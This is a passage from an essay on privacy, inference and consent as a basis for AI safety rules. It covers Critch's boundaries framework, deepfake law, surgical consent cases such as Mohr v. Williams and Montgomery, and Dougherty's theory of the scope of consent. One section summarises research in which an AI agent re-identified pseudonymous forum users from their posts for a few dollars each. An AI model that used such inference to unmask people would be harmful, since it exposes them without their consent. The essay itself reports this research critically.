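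Contextual integrity can support an earlier objection, because the norms of most workplaces let an employee decide when to announce a pregnancy. But it is awkward to describe the inference as a flow of information, since the colleague never sent the information to anyone, and the facts about her coat and her appointments stayed in the office where people had observed them. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) attributes the harm of inference from public posts to facts leaving the context in which someone shared them. That explanation fits a stranger who compiles old posts better than it fits this employer. To condemn the employer, one has to treat the conclusion as new information with its own norm.

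Critch's exfiltration would be zero here, since the software works only from what is already outside her.

### What language models can work out

People were drawing inferences from scattered facts long before AI. *Reading Is Not Leaking* mentions a 1951 exercise in which people used only public sources to reconstruct most of a classified order of battle (a list of military units and their positions). But this kind of inference used to take skilled people a long time, so they rarely did it to anyone unimportant.

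Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their forum posts. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly abstained. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

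These people had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most users of pseudonyms. The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they used AI. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. This test is more realistic, but its results are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

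People can also reveal personal information without writing anything. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) studied over 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. A language model inferred attributes such as party preference, education and employment status from the advertisements alone. It did at least as well as human judges at 1/223 of the cost. Facebook's systems had chosen the advertisements partly based on what they had inferred about each user, so anyone who could see the advertisements could use them to infer the user's attributes. Chen and colleagues point out that a browser extension such as an ad blocker already has the necessary access, because it has to read web pages to work.

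The inferences are often wrong. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred attributes, but for only 39.6% of those about how often someone received social or emotional support. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that accuracy varied widely between models and attributes. The models also guessed about the owners of suspended accounts, for whom they had only a name and a profile picture.

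Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice and mainly reduce the effort required. If so, people who posted under pseudonyms relied on how hard it would be to identify them, much as people before smartphones relied on how little their pockets could hold. Thomson's rights do not depend on how much effort an inference takes, but contextual integrity can take that effort into account, because people form their norms about what to post assuming that nobody will go to such trouble.

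### A rule about inference

An AI system could hardly avoid all inference about people. A medical assistant that missed signs of a stroke would be dangerous, and one that couldn't tell that a user was grieving would be tactless. AI systems also can't easily get consent before making an inference. A system would already have to suspect that someone is an alcoholic before asking permission to infer it. People who post publicly may never interact with the system, so it may have no chance to ask them, and privacy notices that nobody reads don't solve the problem.

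Restricting what the system passes on is more practical, but it is still harder than keeping certain words out of its messages. *InferPriv* (2026) tests AI assistants by giving a second model only an outgoing message and asking it to guess private facts about the writer. The instructions mention requests for transport or a particular meal, which are not private attributes but may suggest one. If an assistant books a hotel room without alcohol in the minibar, the hotel may infer that the user is in recovery, though the user may prefer that to finding alcohol there.

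To choose well, the assistant needs an estimate of what is normal between guests and hotels, which a language model could provide. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to score how sensitive an inference is, based on the type of information, the social context, the expected norm and the possible harm. This may work reasonably well, but it relies on a learned model of social norms, whereas Critch hoped to define boundaries with information and causation alone.

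Information about one person is often also information about another. A user who asks an assistant for advice about a sister's depression can consent to disclosing their own worries, but not to disclosing the sister's illness. *IDP-Bench* tests models on cases like this, where one user's permission does not cover everyone concerned.

### What other people believe

A wrong inference about someone doesn't reveal a secret, but it can still damage them if others believe it. A person's reputation consists of beliefs in other people's heads, so no blanket around that person contains it. Someone could ruin your reputation while you sleep, without changing anything in your body, mind or phone.

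A critic of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* wrote that you could hurt a man without piercing his boundary by creating minds that he would care about, hurting them, and never telling him. Gossip is an everyday example of the same problem. In both cases, what the person cares about is outside any boundary you would find by measuring the person.

Extending the boundary to include everyone's beliefs about you would not help. Those beliefs also belong to the people who hold them, so control over your reputation would give you control over their minds. A rule can therefore restrict only the means people use to change what others believe about you.

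Defamation is the easiest case to cover with a short rule. Roughly, it means publishing a damaging falsehood about someone as fact, and in English and American law truth is generally a defence. An AI system would need to check its claims, which can be difficult, but it would not need a theory of what makes life go well. Judging whether a falsehood is damaging requires some knowledge of what people disapprove of, but a cautious system could skip that step by avoiding all false claims about identifiable people.

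Damaging statements are harder to judge when they are true than when they are false. Suppose a man tells his former partner's employer about her past psychiatric treatment, and a journalist reports that a surgeon concealed a series of avoidable deaths. Both statements are true and damaging, and neither subject consented. Most people would condemn the first disclosure and welcome the second. If disclosure required consent, the surgeon could veto a warning to his patients. Courts that protect private facts therefore often ask whether the public has a legitimate interest in them, which requires a judgement about norms.

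Deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images or recordings of real people, can spread falsehoods like any other lie. A sexual deepfake also seems to wrong the person in it, even when everyone knows it is fake. As in Ripstein's nap example, someone has used what is yours for their own purposes without asking. But other people see your face every day, and may remember it or draw it from memory, so it is much less clear which uses of your face you have a right to forbid than which uses of your bed.

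The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including artificial images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The same year, the Danish government proposed using copyright law to protect people more broadly against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with an exception for satire and parody. Unlike the American law, the Danish proposal depends mainly on whose likeness is used rather than on what an image shows.

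An AI system that generates images could follow a stricter rule than either and never produce a realistic likeness of an identifiable person without that person's permission. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because any violation would appear in the system's own output. But the rule would also prevent some satire and stop police from using the system to age a photograph of a missing child, who can't give permission.

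The five parts of a person's protected sphere compare as follows.

| | Is there a physical separator? | Can anyone detect a crossing? | How far does convention fix the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body | Yes, the skin, though gases and radio signals can get past it | Usually, from contact or a change in the body | A little, mainly for small effects |
| Mind | The skull, but most influences arrive through the senses | Often for drugs and electrodes; for persuasion, its effects look much like those of honest argument | Partly, especially for advertising and persuasion |
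| Devices | Yes for hardware; accounts have passwords and encryption instead | Often, from damage or access records | Largely, through ownership and contracts, though hardly at all for a pacemaker |
| Data | Only while the information stays in one place | Sometimes for copying; inference leaves no trace in the person | Almost entirely, through the norms of each setting |
| Reputation | No | Publication is often visible, but its effect on other people's beliefs is hard to measure | Almost entirely, except for whether a statement is true |

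## What consent is, and how it differs from wanting and benefiting

A secret vaccination, a nap in someone else's bed and a realistic fake of someone's face become much less objectionable if the person concerned agrees beforehand. Philosophers usually explain why agreement makes this difference with the idea of a claim, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld analysed in 1913. You have a claim against someone when they owe you a duty. If a car is yours, for example, other people owe you a duty not to drive it. You also have the power to waive this claim by consenting, which releases the other person from the duty. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019) quotes Schnüriger, who describes consent in these terms and also uses the example of a car.

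Consent is the waiver of a claim. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, gives the example of a boxer. Everyone has a claim not to be punched in the nose, but a boxer waives hers for the length of the match and only against her opponent, so the spectators still may not punch her.

A waiver removes only the duty owed to the person who gives it. In an example from *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022), you let a friend borrow your car to catch a flight. He no longer wrongs you by taking it, but taking it may still be wrong if his trip is unimportant and your family badly needs the car.

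*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) is the standard statement of how strange this power is. People create duties for themselves by promising and remove other people's duties by consenting, sometimes with only a nod, and Hurd calls these powers seemingly magical. In a later review of Peter Westen's book *The Logic of Consent*, she wrote that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties"; the guests may do just what trespassers would have done.

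*The Normative Force of Consent* (Hurd 2024) examines eight accounts of consent. On six of them, consent gives the other person permission to act. On the other two, it only prevents the person who consented from complaining later, and the act itself may still be a serious wrong. An AI system that relied on this weaker consent might avoid complaints without treating anyone well, so a safety rule needs the kind that gives permission.

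### Does consent have to be expressed?

Philosophers disagree about what someone must do to waive a claim. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) holds that consent is the mental state of waiving your objection to an act, and that anything you say or sign is only evidence of it. The best argument for this view is that your claims exist so that you can decide what happens to you. If you decide to lend someone your bike and email them to say so, it seems odd that you haven't given permission just because a spam filter caught the email.

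Renzo imagines a parent watching through a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't reach him but doesn't want him to become a thief, so silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo thinks the son has then not violated the parent's consent, although he has still been disrespectful. Renzo admits that others may see this as forgiveness instead.

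On the other side, the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that it sounds odd to say you consented to an operation but told nobody, though it also notes that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state. Neil Manson goes further in *Permissive consent*, arguing that consent changes another person's reasons through an intention that the other person is meant to recognise, and that nobody can complete such an act in their head.

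I think the best argument for communication is the one from risk. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger imagines a world without consent, where surgery is permissible whenever the patient actually wants it, stably and autonomously. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. People often misjudge what they want, and Arnold may discover partway through that he didn't want this. Beth would then have wronged him and might owe him compensation, so she could reasonably refuse to operate. If Arnold could consent, he could take on that risk himself, but this would help Beth only if she could tell that he had done so. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent must ordinarily be enough, even without a private intention behind it, though she limits which behaviour counts.

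Hybrid views say that consent requires both the state of mind and its communication. They are appealing because they don't count a silent wish or an accidental nod as consent. Bolinger objects that they bring back Beth's problem, since she still can't see what Arnold intends. Renzo proposes instead that full consent requires the right state of mind and a recipient who is sensitive to it. If the recipient isn't, the consent is defective and the recipient may owe an apology or an explanation.

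The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those who think consent is a mental state distinguish doing wrong from deserving blame. On their view, a surgeon who relies on a convincing but insincere "yes" does wrong but isn't to blame, while a surgeon who operates without any evidence of consent is to blame even if the patient had secretly agreed.

Whichever theory of consent is right, an AI system should probably require both a state of mind and an outward sign of it. If the state of mind were enough, a system that was good at predicting people could act on its prediction that you had silently agreed. It might even read your brain to check. Requiring an outward sign prevents this and gives other people something to verify. But if the sign alone were enough, the system could rely on a button tap even when it had good evidence that you had misread the screen. Requiring both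 will sometimes delay people who did agree, but the system can usually ask them again.

### Capacity, information and voluntariness

Not every "yes" waives a claim. Philosophers ask in what respects a person must be competent, informed and free for their "yes" to do so (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*).

Consent requires capacity, so agreement doesn't count if it comes from someone who can't make the decision for themselves, such as a small child or someone who is delirious. Hurd lists youth and insanity among the things that can deprive consent of its moral force. Drunkenness is more controversial. Hurd discusses the philosopher Joan McGregor's proposal that even voluntary intoxication should create a presumption that the person did not consent.

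Consent requires information, so agreement doesn't count if the person doesn't understand what they are agreeing to, for example because the form is in a language they can't read. Lies about particular facts raise further problems. The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that the necessary understanding is minimal, and that it includes knowing that you are giving consent and how to give or refuse it. If they are right, this condition is easier to put in a short rule, because a system could check a few points of understanding without teaching every patient medicine.

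Agreement isn't voluntary if someone extracts it by improper pressure. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger understands the situation and makes a sensible decision, but he has not waived his claim to the wallet. *Forms and conditions* (Simmons 1998) lists coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage as forms of improper pressure. Coercion is the easiest to specify, because one can often ask whether somebody threatened to violate the person's other claims if they refused. Exploitation is harder, because if the only person with water in a desert demands your house for a bottle, he may have threatened only to keep his water. Dalrymple's definition wouldn't help here, because withholding something doesn't pierce a boundary. To say that the bargain is invalid, one needs some idea of a fair price or of what people owe each other.

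### Consented, wanted and beneficial

Someone can validly consent to something they hate, and can want something that is bad for them. All eight combinations of consenting or not, wanting or not, and benefiting or not are possible.

| Consented? | Wanted? | Beneficial? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | You ask for a massage, and it relieves your back pain |
| Yes | Yes | No | You happily get a tattoo, which becomes badly infected |
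| Yes | No | Yes | You dread the dentist but go, and she saves your tooth |
| Yes | No | No | You let someone you dislike come to your party, and he spoils it |
| No | Yes | Yes | A friend hugs you without asking when you were hoping for a hug |
| No | Yes | No | You have given up alcohol but crave it, and someone secretly adds vodka to your juice |
| No | No | Yes | A doctor forces a treatment on you that you refused, and it cures you |
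| No | No | No | A stranger beats you up |

The dental patient arguably does want the treatment overall, because she wants to keep her tooth. The party guest, adapted from Bolinger, is a clearer example of consent without wanting. You can give him permission to come while hoping, all things considered, that he stays at home. You can also consent to something without caring whether it happens. In Renzo's example of lending a car, you may want to give your friend permission as a sign of friendship but not care whether he ever drives it.

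The hug is the most tempting exception to a rule based on consent, because hardly anyone would complain about it and being asked might have spoiled it. The friend was guessing, but friends can usually guess well, and a mistake affects one person, who can step back. An AI system that guessed correctly 99% of the time and acted on its guesses with ten million people a day would make 100,000 mistakes a day.

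The forced cure is a good outcome for the patient, and a system that only maximised benefit would approve it. Such a system would also need information about what benefits people, which a rule about boundaries was meant to make unnecessary. Consent requires less information, because the system only has to determine what the patient decided and whether her decision was valid, which it can be even if she decided badly.

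### Why not pay afterwards?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a state that does little more than protect people's rights. It describes a line in moral space around each person and says that "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". Nozick asked why people shouldn't also be allowed to cross without consent if they fully compensate the victim afterwards. He defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

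One of Nozick's answers is about who gets the gains from an exchange. Suppose a film company would pay up to $500 to use your garden for a day, and you would accept as little as $100. If the company has to ask, you will probably agree on a price in between. If it can use the garden first and compensate you afterwards, it owes you only $100 and keeps the whole $400 gain. Nozick sees no reason why the person who crosses the boundary should get all of it. A court could instead order the company to pay whatever you would have agreed on, but he thinks the best way to find that price is to negotiate it.

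Nozick's other main answer is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour was lucky. But the same person would be nervous all month if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do." Compensating the people whose arms are broken, even for their earlier fear, does nothing for everyone else who was afraid. Nozick therefore thinks there is a public interest in prohibiting such acts.

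Nozick recognises that the fear is puzzling, since by hypothesis the victims will end up no worse off. He suggests that people fear parts of a package, such as pain or humiliation, even when they would welcome the package as a whole. He also admits that the explanation would not be very deep if people who grew up among random assaults could learn to tolerate the risk. Not every boundary crossing is frightening, either. Nozick says he would not spend a month worrying that someone might take his car if he knew he would be fully compensated.

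These answers seem incomplete to me. An AI system might become good at predicting the price people would have negotiated, which would weaken the argument about gains. The argument from fear doesn't explain what was wrong with the one undiscovered nap in your bed, where full compensation would be zero. Nozick mentions a better reason for that case, that crossing a boundary and paying compensation uses people as means, but he says little about it.

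Mack makes a related criticism. Nozick opens the book by saying that there are things nobody may do to people, so Mack finds it surprising that he here treats a right as basically a claim to compensation. On Mack's reading, the right becomes a prohibition only when proper compensation is impossible or very difficult to work out. A safety rule based on this view would weaken as machines got better at calculating compensation.

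Nozick allows some boundary crossings without prior consent, but with compensation, when asking is impossible or extremely difficult, as with a man spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He says that people who worry they might foolishly consent to something can bind themselves by contract, and that others can't reasonably be restricted to protect a person from fear of himself. That was a good reply in 1974, but it is less convincing now that AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters, because people could reasonably fear what the other party will talk them into.

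### Two paramecia

Critch's test for a violation is a formal counterpart to consent. Under this test, crossing a boundary is a violation if it does not accord with the other party's decision rule. In an example from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a single-celled paramecium called Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with another called Bailey. The exchange passes the test if Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too.

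With V for interior, A for action and P for perception, as before, a decision rule r has this form:

r : (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) → probabilities for (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁)

The rule leaves out the environment Eₜ, so under the rule, the outside affects the organism only through perception. Critch measures the rule's error by, for example, how surprised you would be on average by what the organism does next if you predicted it with the rule. He derives from his definitions that the error can be zero at every moment only if infiltration is zero.

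This raises a difficulty that Critch does not discuss. While Bailey is open, DNA is entering its interior, so infiltration is probably above zero and the rule no longer describes Bailey perfectly. The test makes more sense applied to the moment when Bailey was still closed and its rule led it to open. That is closer to human consent, in which a decision comes before what it permits. But Critch stresses that a decision rule only predicts what the organism will do, whether its decisions are good or bad, which causes problems in harder cases.

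When a stranger kisses someone who is asleep, the sleeper's body still responds to the touch, so in a minimal sense her decision rule is operating the whole time. The kiss fails Critch's test only if the test requires a positive decision to open the boundary, and not just a lack of resistance. This requirement matters more for people, whom anyone can touch while they sleep, than for paramecia, whose membranes normally keep others out.

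Critch's test gives the wrong answer when someone is deceived. Hurd discusses a woman who has sex with a man because she mistakenly believes he is Robert Redford. Everything that influenced her came through her senses, and her decision rule operated as usual. But Hurd holds that she did not consent to sex with this man. He might still not be liable for rape if he reasonably believed she was consenting. If he had deliberately caused her mistake, there would still be no violation under Critch's test.

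Someone could also tamper with the decision rule itself. If a man drugs a woman's drink to make her agreeable, her altered rule may lead her to say yes. The drug may count as infiltration, and one could then judge her later decisions by the rule she would have had without it. If he changes her over several months through flattery and lies, his influence may not count as infiltration. There is also no obvious earlier rule to use instead, since people's ways of deciding change all the time through ordinary learning. Critch lists changes in preferences among the problems he hopes a theory of boundaries will help with.

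The hardest case is the virus that a cell "lets in" as it does food. The reader who raised it in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* joked that cells do this "against their better judgement", but a cell has no judgement. Critch's requirement that a living system's decisions tend to preserve it can still distinguish food from the virus without mentioning preferences, because food helps the cell to continue and the virus may destroy it.

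However, this is a test of benefit, or at least survival, not consent. Force-feeding a hunger striker would pass because it keeps him alive, while a volunteer who knowingly agreed to a dangerous experiment and died would count as the victim of a violation. For a cell, the two standards hardly differ, since nobody thinks a cell has a right to make bad decisions.

Critch speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He recommends the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on people, as a model of how a powerful institution should treat humans. Under that report, consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness, and the paramecium test includes none of these.

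### Harms that consent may not permit

Even valid consent may have limits. As Nozick explains, John Locke thought that you can't give someone permission to kill you, because you have no right to kill yourself and can't give someone a right you don't have. Nozick disagreed, holding that you may permit anyone to do anything to you unless you have an obligation to a third party not to allow it. Most legal systems are closer to Locke's view. Simmons notes that they don't enforce agreements to become a slave or to let someone kill you.

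The best-known English case is *R v Brown* (1993), in which a group of men had taken part in sadomasochistic acts in private. All of them had agreed, and none had complained to the police. The House of Lords upheld their convictions for assault and wounding by three votes to two. The majority held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm unless there is a good reason for it, such as surgery or sport. A boxer may therefore legally do more damage to an opponent than some of these men did to each other. The judges relied on a view about which purposes justify an injury, and that view can't be derived from where the body's boundary lies.

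Chris Lakin, who compiled the posts on boundaries, remarked that consent doesn't always cancel a violation, but gave no example. In some of the cases he had in mind, the consent may have been invalid, so the person never waived the claim. In the rest, either the person has no power to waive the claim, as in Locke's case, or the waiver works but the act is wrong for another reason, as with the borrowed car.

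Someone writing a safety rule could avoid choosing between these explanations by forbidding AI systems to kill, maim or enslave anyone, even with consent. This would add only a few words to the rule, and although it is open to Nozick's objection that it is paternalistic, that seems acceptable while the systems are new. But a surgical robot would then have to refuse to amputate a gangrenous leg, so the rule would need an exception for medicine, and somebody would have to decide what counts as medicine.

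## What exactly was agreed to: surgery and the scope of consent

Even when a patient's consent is valid, the surgeon still has to work out its scope, meaning the set of actions it covers. In 1905 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the scope of consent in the case of a patient who had agreed to an operation on her right ear and woke up to find that the surgeon had operated on her left.

According to Judge Brown's opinion in *Mohr v. Williams*, the patient went to an ear specialist in St. Paul about her right ear. He found a perforated eardrum, a large polyp and some small bones that were probably diseased. He couldn't examine the left ear fully because something was blocking it. She consulted her family doctor and agreed to an operation on the right ear. Once she was unconscious, the specialist looked again and decided that the right ear was better than he had expected, but that the left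 had dead bone in its inner wall. He showed this to the family doctor, who was there at her request and did not object, and then operated on the left ear.

Brown accepted that the surgeon had operated skilfully and that the operation was generally beneficial, although the patient claimed that it had badly damaged her hearing. But he held that a patient's agreement authorises a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The operation was an assault and battery unless a jury found that she had authorised the change or that there was an emergency. The surgeon's good faith and any benefit to the patient could affect only how much he had to pay her. The family doctor's silence did not settle the matter in the surgeon's favour. The patient had asked him to come because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and nothing showed that she had authorised him to make decisions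 for her.

The surgeon's best defence is that the patient agreed to an operation on a diseased ear and got one. But "an operation on the right ear" is an equally true description of what she agreed to, and it doesn't describe what he did, because he operated on the left.

### Agreeing to a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this problem affects all consent. In *Some limits of informed consent* (O'Neill 2003), she argues that people consent to a proposition describing an action, never simply to the action itself. Belief and hope are also attitudes towards propositions. Philosophers call such attitudes opaque because someone can hold them towards one description of a thing but not another. For example, you might believe that the woman at the bus stop is a stranger without believing that your new boss is a stranger, even though they are the same person.

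O'Neill concludes that you can consent to A without consenting to B if you don't realise that A entails B. The same is true if A is well known to cause B but you have never heard of the connection. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill 2001), she gives the example of a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. On her view, the patient has not consented to receiving the bad news.

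O'Neill's best-known example comes from Alder Hey, an English hospital. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill says the parents were right as a point of logic, since agreeing to one description is not agreeing to the other, even though organs consist of tissue. They were right, but the example doesn't need opacity. Removing an organ entails removing tissue, but not the reverse, so even parents who saw every implication of what they had signed would not have agreed to the loss of an organ. The hospital's mistake was to treat permission for something general as permission for the most drastic version of it.

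This mistake is common, and so is describing a procedure to patients inaccurately. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy* analyses forum posts by women who had a hysteroscopy, an examination of the inside of the womb. One woman had heard beforehand that it was "like a smear", but she found it far more invasive and fainted afterwards. She had agreed to a hysteroscopy, but her idea of what it involved came from that comparison.

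O'Neill says consent is opaque, but she does not think doctors should therefore describe everything, because any description can be made longer and patients can only take in so much. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) also argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Ordinary people seem to value detail without insisting on it. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a woman had validly consented to donate her eggs to research. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated her consent 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when she had received broad information and 4.87 when she had received none.

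O'Neill's remedy is to give people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to change their minds. This would work well for a research volunteer, who can ask questions for months and then leave. It helps much less in surgery, where the patient can neither ask questions nor withdraw after the anaesthetic takes effect. O'Neill also admits that the removal of an appendix cannot be reversed.

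Opacity also can't fully explain what consent permits. No patient has in mind the number of stitches or the angle of the blade, but a surgeon who chooses these doesn't assault the patient. So the permission must extend beyond what the patient was thinking of, and there has to be some way to tell how far.

### The second tumour

Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is about which actions a person's consent covers. The main rival to the book's view is the mental account, on which an action is within the scope of your consent if and only if you intend to release the other person from their duty not to do it. This gives you a lot of control, since nobody can gain a permission you didn't mean to give. Elise Woodard's review illustrates Dougherty's objection to this account with an example. You tell a friend to bring her dog to your summer home, picturing a golden retriever and privately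 intending that no Labrador should come. Her dog is a Labrador. It still seems that she may bring the dog, because you told her to.

Dougherty replaces intention with evidence of intention. Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the resulting Due Diligence Principle. In slightly simplified form, an action is within the scope of your consent if and only if:

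- you have given consent and not withdrawn it;
- the reliable evidence available to the other person sufficiently supports the interpretation that you intend your words or behaviour to apply to this action;
- the evidence they would have after making the enquiries they ought to make supports it too.

Evidence is reliable if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on what the consent meant. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what one person knows about the other. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

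Suppose a surgeon is removing a tumour from a woman's colon, as she agreed, and finds a second one. It may be slightly further along the colon, so he would only have to take out a longer piece. Or it may be on her only remaining ovary, and removing it would leave her infertile.

On the mental account, the scope of her consent depends on what she intended, and she may never have thought about a second tumour. Neither of these is covered if she meant to permit the removal of "the tumour", but both are, including the one on the ovary, if she meant "the cancer". A defender could plausibly say that her intention had unspoken limits, but the surgeon would have to infer them from the same evidence that Dougherty's principle uses.

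Dougherty's principle gives more sensible results. The consent form, their conversations and normal surgical practice are probably evidence that she meant to allow a longer cut in the colon. They aren't evidence that she meant to give up having children, and a mistake about this would be very serious. The evidence has to concern what she meant her actual agreement to cover, so the surgeon can't rely on his confidence that she would say yes if asked. He should finish the agreed operation and ask her when she wakes, unless waiting would be dangerous enough for him to appeal to an emergency instead of her consent.

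Brown's rule is more generous to the surgeon. It allows a surgeon who discovers an unexpected condition during an agreed operation to extend the operation if leaving the condition untreated would endanger the patient's life or health. Most tumours endanger health, so this could cover the ovary. Brown refused to apply the exception to the ear partly because the surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination. It seems odd for a patient's rights to depend on how the surgeon found the problem, though the distinction discourages surgeons from looking for other conditions to treat.

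An explicit refusal makes the case much easier. The legal article *Contentment is not consent* points out that refusing doesn't require the understanding that valid consent requires, because someone who refuses is only declining to let another person exercise a power over them. If the woman had said "leave my ovaries alone", the surgeon could have treated this as a limit on her consent without checking that she understood the risks of keeping them.

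Ichikawa objects that Dougherty confuses what someone consented to with how sure others must be about it. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. The doctor isn't sure that the patient understood, and later makes enquiries that settle the matter. On Dougherty's principle, the biopsy was outside the scope of consent before the enquiries and inside it afterwards, although the patient did nothing in between. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the patient had consented all along, and that a doctor who went ahead without checking would have been reckless but not guilty of assault. Woodard has a similar worry, and adds that the principle is very demanding, since people must weigh conventions, context, history, personality and stakes before they know what they may do.

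Ichikawa's description of the biopsy seems better, but the disagreement matters mostly for what the doctor owes the patient afterwards. On both views, the doctor should check before doing the biopsy. An AI system deciding whether to act could follow Dougherty's principle even if the principle is wrong as a theory of consent. Woodard's objection is more serious for such a system, because the rule is no longer very short if the system has to judge which interpretations are reasonable and how much is at stake.

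### Which risks the patient must hear about

A patient can know exactly what the surgeon will remove and still not know what might go wrong. In law, a risk is material if the doctor has a duty to make the patient aware of it. British courts used to decide which risks were material mainly by the *Bolam* test, a professional standard named after an English case of 1957. Under it, a doctor could generally leave out a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the omission as proper. The UK Supreme Court rejected this standard for the disclosure of risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), where Lord Kerr and Lord Reed gave the main judgment.

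Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which makes large babies more likely. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought serious injury was very unlikely and that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck. He was short of oxygen for the 12 minutes it took to free him, and he has cerebral palsy.

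The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because expert witnesses had defended the obstetrician's silence as acceptable practice. The Supreme Court decided in Montgomery's favour and held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The courts also disagreed about how to describe the risk. The Scottish judges considered the risk of a grave injury to the baby, which was tiny. The Supreme Court considered the risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck, which was about one in ten and was itself frightening and dangerous for the mother. Kerr and Reed wrote that percentages alone don't determine whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment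 and what the alternatives are. They cited *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

One could apply the professional standard by asking doctors what they usually tell people, without knowing anything about the patient, but the new test requires some knowledge of her values. Lady Hale said in a separate opinion that a patient may value natural childbirth enough to accept the risks, or may prefer to give it up to avoid them, whatever doctors think.

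However, the doctor doesn't need to know everything the patient values. To warn a pianist about possible nerve damage in her hand, a surgeon needs to know that her hands matter to her. He doesn't need to know how many years of life she would trade for being able to play, because she can work that out herself once he warns her. The doctor's duty also covers only what he should reasonably be aware of, and a patient can decline to hear about the risks.

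Telling every patient everything would not remove the need for judgement. Kerr and Reed say that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely getting a signature. They accept that their test makes lawsuits less predictable than the *Bolam* test did, but think it is justified anyway. That unpredictability would be a bigger problem for anyone who wants to verify in advance that a machine will follow the rule.

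Montgomery sued for negligence, whereas the patient in *Mohr* sued for assault and battery. A safety rule could make the same distinction. A system that operates on the wrong ear has exceeded the patient's consent, and a record of what she agreed to is often enough to show this. If the system instead fails to mention a risk, it has been careless in obtaining her consent. Only the second case requires judging what matters to her, so the prohibition on exceeding consent could be fairly short even if the duty to inform could not.

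### Lies and deal-breakers

Deception makes these failures harder to distinguish. Suppose someone offers to dye your hair chestnut brown, you agree, and the dye is really pink. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty says you permitted only the chestnut dye, so you did not validly consent to what happened.

Dougherty applies the same reasoning to sex. A feature of the encounter is a deal-breaker if the other person is unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead when it is present. Dougherty argues that anyone who culpably deceives someone about a deal-breaker has sex without that person's valid consent, and that this is always seriously wrong. The lie may be about a job, a natural hair colour or a wish for a relationship. Dougherty is arguing against the "Lenient Thesis", Dougherty's name for the view that lies about such personal features are only minor wrongs.

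The obvious objection is that this condemns trivial lies far too harshly. Dougherty replies in part that most trivial lies aren't about deal-breakers. Someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation has done nothing seriously wrong if the truth would make no difference to the stranger's later decision to have sex. Dougherty also accepts that a person who reasonably didn't know about a deal-breaker may have a full excuse. In the remaining cases, Dougherty thinks that people's intuitions about sexual ethics have changed too much in recent decades to be reliable, and that it is up to each person which features of a sexual encounter matter.

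*Consent and Deception* defends the lenient view, arguing that deception need not seriously undermine consent and that some deceptions are worse than others, in sex as elsewhere. Most people agree, but we still need a way to tell which deceptions are serious.

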